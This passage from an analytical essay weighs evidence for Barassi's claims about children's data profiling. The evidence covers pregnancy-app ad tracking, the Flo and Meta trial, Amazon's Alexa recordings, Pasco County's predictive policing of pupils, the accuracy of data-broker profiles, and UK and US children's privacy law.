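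In the same year the Digital Futures Commission, a British research group, reported that Google Classroom and ClassDojo, an app that connects teachers with parents, were not complying with data protection law. Greenhalgh's *new report on Google Classroom and ClassDojo* quotes the commission's description of schools as only nominally in charge of their pupils' data, with little knowledge of or control over what companies do with it. Jay, the school trustee, likewise told Barassi that his school had little choice of supplier. But companies update school software constantly, so a 2022 finding can't show what a homework platform sends in 2026.

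The Mozilla Foundation (2025) hired the security firm 7ASecurity to try to break into ten popular connected toys, including a children's tablet, a robot and smartwatches, and the firm found widespread weaknesses. According to Axios' *Your kid's holiday toy could be a listening device, report says* (2025), an intruder could talk to a child through a toy's speaker or obtain names, birthdates and locations. These weaknesses add a danger from strangers that Barassi's account of corporate profiling mostly leaves aside, but they do not show that manufacturers sell the data they collect.

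In 2026 the security site Cybernews came closer to Barassi's question by examining ten Android apps that accompany AI toys and robots. TechRadar's *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* reports that Cybernews found third-party trackers in seven of them, including two for advertising, two for profiling and one for location. Trackers let outside companies collect data from an app, but to learn what these trackers send, someone would have to record the traffic, as Grundy's team did.

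In January 2026, *AI Toys* (2026), by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, rated the risk of such toys "unacceptable" after tests of Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 with accounts set to ages 6 to 13. It reported that some AI toys listen all the time and collect voice recordings, transcripts and patterns of behaviour, and that companies often share this data or train AI models on it. The toys' "parental insights", which are presented as assessments of a child's development, were frequently inaccurate. Barassi's work with families had led her to predict this combination of intimate data and unreliable conclusions, although here the parents receive the faulty assessment. Other recent testing has had little to do with data. The US PIRG Education Fund tried seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report, but the results that made news, in Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In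 Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), were about what two of the toys told the researchers.

### The pregnancy apps, ten years on

*Expecting (Targeted Ads)?* (Jo, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of Barassi's claim that profiling begins before birth. In October 2025 the team installed 20 Android apps for tracking periods, fertility and pregnancy. An experimenter ran up to eight scripted sessions in each app, such as recording a period, a pregnancy or a pregnancy loss, while the team decrypted and saved the outgoing traffic. They collected 7,829 requests to advertising services and searched them for anything from which an outsider could learn more than that the app was on the phone. The pregnancy sessions produced 2,663 of these requests, at least two and a half times as many as any other kind of record-keeping session.

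Five of the 20 apps revealed something about the user, though how much varied greatly. Four of them, BabyCenter, What to Expect, The Bump and Pregnancy+, were in Barassi's 2016 sample. Pregnancy+ attached the same maternal health label to every session, while The Bump's requests suggested which part of the app the user was in. BabyCenter and What to Expect sent the stage of the pregnancy, and the researchers confirmed in the apps' code that these values came from what the user had entered.

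What to Expect also revealed pregnancy losses. When the experimenter recorded one, a field that normally described the user went blank, and another field, empty in every other session, gave the week as 17. Jo and colleagues concluded from the code that the disclosure was probably accidental and that the developers may even have been trying to prevent it. The woman who could not stop the growth updates in 2013 had faced a similar failure, in which the system had no proper way to record that her pregnancy had ended.

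The other 15 apps showed no such leakage, even though many of them carried advertising. *Privacy, Data Sharing, and Data Security Policies of Women's mHealth Apps*, a review of policies, found much wider sharing, with 20 of 23 apps passing user data to third parties. The review counted any sharing with an outside company, while the traffic test looked only at advertising services. The researchers who ran the test also had to leave out popular apps, including Flo and Clue, because the login did not work in their set-up, and they would have overlooked any data that an app had encoded.

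Jo and colleagues find the variation encouraging, because users can get much more privacy by choosing a different app. This fits better with Barassi's early observation that pregnancy apps are not all alike than with her later view that tracking is unavoidable. But the choice only helps users who know which apps are more private, and a research team had to intercept traffic and decompile code to find out.

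### Following a due date

A due date is enough to work out how far along a pregnancy is. Suppose a woman enters 1 March 2027 as her due date in BabyCenter and opens the app on 21 September 2026, 161 days earlier. Doctors count a full pregnancy as 280 days, so she is 119 days, or 17 weeks, pregnant.

BabyCenter's privacy policy was about 10,000 words long when Barassi was writing her book. In it, the company said that it shared the data it collected with affiliates and partners, and named 16 advertising technology firms, including Google and Amazon, that "may have information about you". Readers could not tell from this whether the shared data included due dates.

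BabyCenter's code converts the stage of a pregnancy into a short label for advertisers, and the app includes the label in requests to Google's advertising services. In this format, week 17 becomes "preg17,tri2", a label that Jo and colleagues recorded from What to Expect. The label omits the due date, but anyone who receives it can estimate the date closely. If the app counts completed weeks, a woman in week 17 on 21 September is 119 to 125 days pregnant and has 155 to 161 days left, so her baby is due between 23 February and 1 March.

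After the birth, the label gives the baby's age, which BabyCenter's code calculates from the date of birth. For a baby of seven months and three weeks, it is "post7m_3w". In the MIT Press article, Barassi asked whether data companies know children's exact ages. In October 2025, two of the apps she had studied were sending Google's advertising services a child's age in months and weeks, assuming the parent had entered it correctly.

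Nobody outside Google can see what happens next. The company might discard the label after using it to choose an advertisement, store it with other information about the phone, or pass it to firms bidding for the advertising space. The last possibility is serious because, as Jo and colleagues point out, US federal law enforcement agencies have obtained surveillance data from the markets where this bidding happens. Jo and colleagues do not report that pregnancy labels were among that data.

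A company would have to do several things to make the due date part of the child's own profile: keep the date, link the phone to the mother and the mother to a named child, and maintain those links as the child grew up. Each step is technically possible, but a test of network traffic can follow the data only as far as the first server. An investigator would need a company's internal records to find out whether it had taken the remaining steps.

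## Whether childhood data is used to judge people

Barassi argues that organisations join a child's data traces into a profile, keep it for years and use it to judge the child. Court and regulatory records are the best available test of these later steps in her argument, because courts and regulators can compel companies to produce source code, internal documents and sworn testimony, none of which Barassi could obtain.

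### The data-broker report

For its 2014 report, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went beyond privacy policies by ordering nine data brokers, in December 2012, to hand over information about their business. The FTC (2014) said that brokers held data on nearly every American consumer. One of the nine had information on more than 1.4 billion transactions, and seven had shared information with another broker in the study.

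This is strong evidence that brokers join data about adults from different sources. They combined shopping records with social media activity, magazine subscriptions and political affiliations, and used the combined data to infer people's income, ethnicity and health. They also sorted people by health topics, including pregnancy, but that label describes a woman and not her child. There is weaker evidence that profiles last. Some brokers stored data indefinitely, which the Commission considered unnecessary and a security risk.

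The Commission's report mostly describes how data could be used to judge people. In her 2018 keynote, Barassi quoted its example of a "Diabetes Interest" category, which a food company could use to offer discounts on sugar-free products and an insurer could use to mark someone as a higher risk. The Commission did not say that an insurer had done so. But brokers sold "risk mitigation" products as well as marketing lists, and the Commission wanted any company that used such a product to limit a customer's transaction to name the broker, presumably because it thought brokers' information could prevent people from buying something or getting a service.

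According to Mondaq's *In Long Awaited Report on Data Brokers FTC Expresses Concerns*, the Commission urged brokers to do more to avoid collecting information from children and teenagers, particularly for marketing. It also asked them to take precautions against customers using data for inappropriate decisions about who is eligible for something. This advice suggests that the Commission was worried about minors' data, but it does not show how much of it the brokers held. Barassi went further in the keynote, where she listed among the things "we know so far" that children's traces are sold and used for predictive analytics. The Fordham researchers, who got a broker to offer them a list of teenage girls, provide better evidence than the Commission that children's traces are sold.

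### What Flo sent to Facebook

The legal cases over Flo, a period and ovulation tracker, came closer to the data trail that Barassi describes. In January 2021, the FTC (2021) alleged that Flo had promised to keep users' health data private and then disclosed data from millions of them to outside firms, including the analytics divisions of Facebook and Google. The settlement, finalised later that year, required Flo to get users' consent before sharing their health information and to tell the firms that had received data to destroy it. This is weaker than ordering those firms directly.

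Women who used the app between November 2016 and February 2019 brought their own lawsuit. Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the trial evidence in his *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025). Serge Egelman, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified for the women, had tested old versions of the app, read its source code and captured the data it sent.

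Every new Flo user had to complete a short survey, which began by asking whether she wanted to get pregnant or just track her cycle. Later versions added the option "I'm pregnant" and asked for the week of pregnancy so that the app could calculate a due date. Each time the user tapped "Next", the app ran a component that Facebook supplied to app developers. The component recorded which question she had answered and a value for her answer, and sent both to Facebook's parent company, Meta.

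When the app asked for the date of a user's last period, Meta learned only whether she had given one. But it also received her age and her reason for using the app, and once she had finished the survey, it received Flo's calculation of her status, which was either a point in her cycle or pregnancy. Meta received device and advertising identifiers with this information. Donato wrote that Meta collected the identifiers to match the data to a particular person's Facebook profile, and that it wanted the data for advertising.

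Unlike a recording of network traffic, such as the one Jo and colleagues made of BabyCenter, the trial evidence could show why the recipient wanted an identifier. It supports Barassi's claim that companies set out to join intimate data to individuals, though in this case the individual was the mother. Meta argued that the case should exclude pregnancy information because the three women who represented the others at trial had not been pregnant when they took the survey, but Donato refused. The children whose mothers reported pregnancies to Flo in those years are now about seven to ten years old, but to profile them Meta would still have needed to link them to their mothers' accounts.

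On 1 August 2025, the jury unanimously found that Meta had eavesdropped on or recorded the women's confidential communications without their consent. It did not have to decide whether anyone had used the data to judge the women, because under the California Invasion of Privacy Act the violation is complete once the recording is made, and a victim can claim $5,000 without proving actual damage. The verdict is therefore evidence that Meta collected the data, but not that any of the women lost a job or paid a higher insurance premium because of it.

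It is still uncertain how much that collection will cost Meta. In *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), part of its filing for the first quarter of 2026, Meta said the plaintiffs were seeking $5,000 each for up to about 1.6 million people, or $8 billion in total. *Meta's litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026) gave a lower figure that August.

The other companies settled for far less. *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc* (2026), a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the women's law firms, puts the total at $59.5 million. Google is paying $48 million of this and Flo $8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo App's $56 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Nod* (2026), and the class has about 12 million members. The total comes to less than $5 per person before lawyers' fees. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual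 App Deal* reports that at the end of October 2026 the judge said he would give final approval and cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5%.

### The recordings Amazon kept

In the Alexa case, the data came directly from children. In May 2023 the FTC and the US Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, and of failing to delete all of a child's data when parents asked. According to the FTC, the recordings helped Amazon train Alexa to understand children, whose speech differs from adults'. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay a $25 million penalty and delete inactive child accounts.

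This is better evidence that children's data can last than anything in the broker report. It also supports Barassi's 2018 complaint about how Amazon archives family data. But the government described Amazon using the voices for product development, to learn how children talk, and did not accuse it of scoring or ranking the children.

### Pasco County's list of pupils

In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used children's records to judge them. It began a programme called "Intelligence Led Policing" in 2011. *Using Student Data to Identify Future Criminals* (Lieberman, 2020) described a secret list of middle and high school pupils whom the office considered potential criminals. The office had drawn on their grades, their disciplinary records and files from the state's child-welfare department.

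The Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted* quotes the sheriff's office manual, which said police would not normally know which children had "low intelligence" or came from "broken homes". "Fortunately," it continued, "these records are available to us." The school district had given the sheriff access to its Early Warning System, which tracked every pupil's grades, attendance and behaviour to find those at risk of failing. The district was also paying the sheriff $2.3 million a year to station 32 deputies in its schools.

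According to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program*, a single D in a semester, three to four absences in a quarter, or having been the victim of a personal crime was enough to mark a pupil as "at risk". Student Privacy Compass' *The Trouble With Pasco County's Predictive Policing Program* reports that the sheriff's office told the newspaper the list was not intended to identify future criminals. But the journalists found at least five passages in the manual that described at-risk pupils as potential criminals and offenders.

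The sheriff's office kept another list, of "prolific offenders", using an algorithm to pick out people it expected to offend again. The consequences of being on this list are better documented. Many of those listed were juveniles, including 15-year-old Rio Wojtecki, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024). Deputies visited people on the list several times a month and arrested some who did not pay the resulting fines. Four residents sued in 2021 and later received a total of $105,000. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), written for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented them, reported that the sheriff had admitted repeated constitutional violations and promised never to resume the programme.

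The settlement is strong evidence that deputies acted on a list that included children. It is weaker evidence that deputies visited anyone because of a bad grade, since the lawsuit centred on the prolific offenders and the sheriff's office used school records for the other list, of at-risk pupils. Techdirt wrote that those pupils faced the same harassment. Even if some of them never met a deputy, the office had put them in a category they did not know about and could not challenge.

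It was hard to hold the schools or the sheriff to account. Southern Legal Counsel had to go to court for the programme's records on behalf of a Muslim civil rights organisation. Student Privacy Compass' *U.S. Department of Education Opens an Investigation into Pasco County's Predictive Policing* welcomed the department's investigation into the district's data sharing. In 2024 the Justice Department reached a settlement with the school district over discrimination against pupils with disabilities, but a local coalition noted in the Southern Poverty Law Center's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement* that the settlement did not directly address the policing programme.

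Pasco County is the best support for Barassi's phrase "datafied citizen", because the state was judging these pupils, whose families could hardly refuse to have grades recorded. But it involved none of the companies that dominate her book. Officials combined a few public databases while the children were still at school, and needed no data broker, pregnancy app or decades-long profile.

Her longer-term forecast, that data from early childhood will affect adults, has hardly had time to come true. Even the first children of What to Expect's users are only 16 or 17, and few have applied for a mortgage, a graduate job or their own insurance policy. To find evidence for the forecast, someone would have to trace a particular refusal back to data collected years earlier, and applicants rarely see the data behind a decision.

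### Whether a wrong profile has power

Pia's half-kept baby log showed how unreliable data can enter a system. In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) tested the accuracy of the audiences that data brokers sell to advertisers, such as people of a particular age and sex. They checked more than 90 audiences from 19 brokers against what they knew about the people in them. The brokers' profiles improved the chance of finding someone with a single desired attribute by between 0% and 77% on average, compared with choosing people at random. If 20 in every 100 people have the attribute, an audience of 100 at the top of that range would include about 35 people who have it and 65 who don't.

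Accuracy also depends on who is profiled. In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (2024), Neumann, Tucker and colleagues reported further tests with 15 brokers. Better-off people were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one, partly because they spent more time online and owned more devices. Barassi found that datafication burdened poorer parents more, and these tests suggest that profiles of them may also be less accurate. However, both studies tested profiles sold for advertising, and neither followed children.

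Barassi's 2018 chapter treats the inaccuracy of such profiles as the most serious problem, because data about a family lose their context when somebody else analyses them. An obvious objection is that profiles this poor cannot have much power. An advertiser who pays for them wastes money, and a lender who relied on them would make bad loans and eventually stop using them.

The objection is convincing when the organisation that makes the mistake also bears the loss. A nappy company that advertises to a childless man wastes a fraction of a penny and does him no harm. But a lender that turns away a reliable borrower loses only the profit on one loan and will probably never learn of its mistake, while the borrower may lose a house. Pasco's deputies suffered even less from their errors, because they had no customers to lose and the settlement came thirteen years after the programme began. Barassi's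 reply is therefore strongest for public authorities and for private decisions whose mistakes stay hidden.

But collecting or using people's data can be wrong even when the data is accurate. The grades and absences in Pasco's files may have been correct. The sheriff's office was wrong to use them for policing and drew the wrong conclusions from them, so more accurate records would not have helped the pupils. In the Flo case, the defendants argued before trial that some users' entries might be fake, but the judge was satisfied that Flo's own data could identify those. The women won because Meta had recorded their answers without permission, not because it had misunderstood them.

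### What the law restricts

Since Barassi's book appeared, British and American regulators have in places reduced the law's dependence on parental consent, which she considers the wrong foundation.

Barassi sent her home life data report to the consultation that led to the UK's children's code. The code took effect in September 2020 and gave companies a year to comply. It applies to online services that under-18s are likely to use. Companies should set privacy to "high" by default and leave profiling switched off unless they have a compelling reason that takes account of the child's interests. These defaults help families who never open the settings menu. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces the code through general data protection law and can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a pregnancy app for adults is largely outside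 the code, even if it collects a baby's name and date of birth.

In the United States, the FTC revised its children's privacy rule in 2025 and gave most companies until April 2026 to comply. The rule covers children under 13. A company must now get separate consent from parents before disclosing a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. A parent can therefore let a child use an app without agreeing to share the child's data with advertisers. The company must not keep the data indefinitely. The definition of personal information now includes biometric identifiers such as voiceprints. These changes address much of the Alexa complaint. But only the FTC and state attorneys general can enforce the rule, so a family cannot sue under it.

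The American rule protects information that a company collects from a child, so it doesn't cover what a mother types into an app about her pregnancy. The women in the Flo case won under a 1967 California eavesdropping law, but their victory still depended on whether they had consented. If Flo and Meta had described the sharing plainly and persuaded users to tick a box, the jury might have reached a different verdict, even though users would have had no more influence over what happened to their data.

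British law has a similar weakness when it comes to smart devices. The Information Commissioner's Office published draft guidance for their manufacturers in June 2025, nearly seven years after Barassi asked it to take home life data seriously. Guidance can explain how existing rules apply to a family's smart speaker, but it cannot change the definition of personal data as information about an identifiable living individual, so it does not resolve Barassi's objection about shared household data. The word "living" also makes it doubtful that a fetus has any data rights separate from its mother's.

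In May 2023 the FTC proposed changes to an earlier privacy order against Meta, including a ban on using minors' data for any commercial purpose. The ban would not depend on parents. Meta challenged the proceeding in two federal court cases, and in July 2025 the FTC put it on hold until both are resolved.
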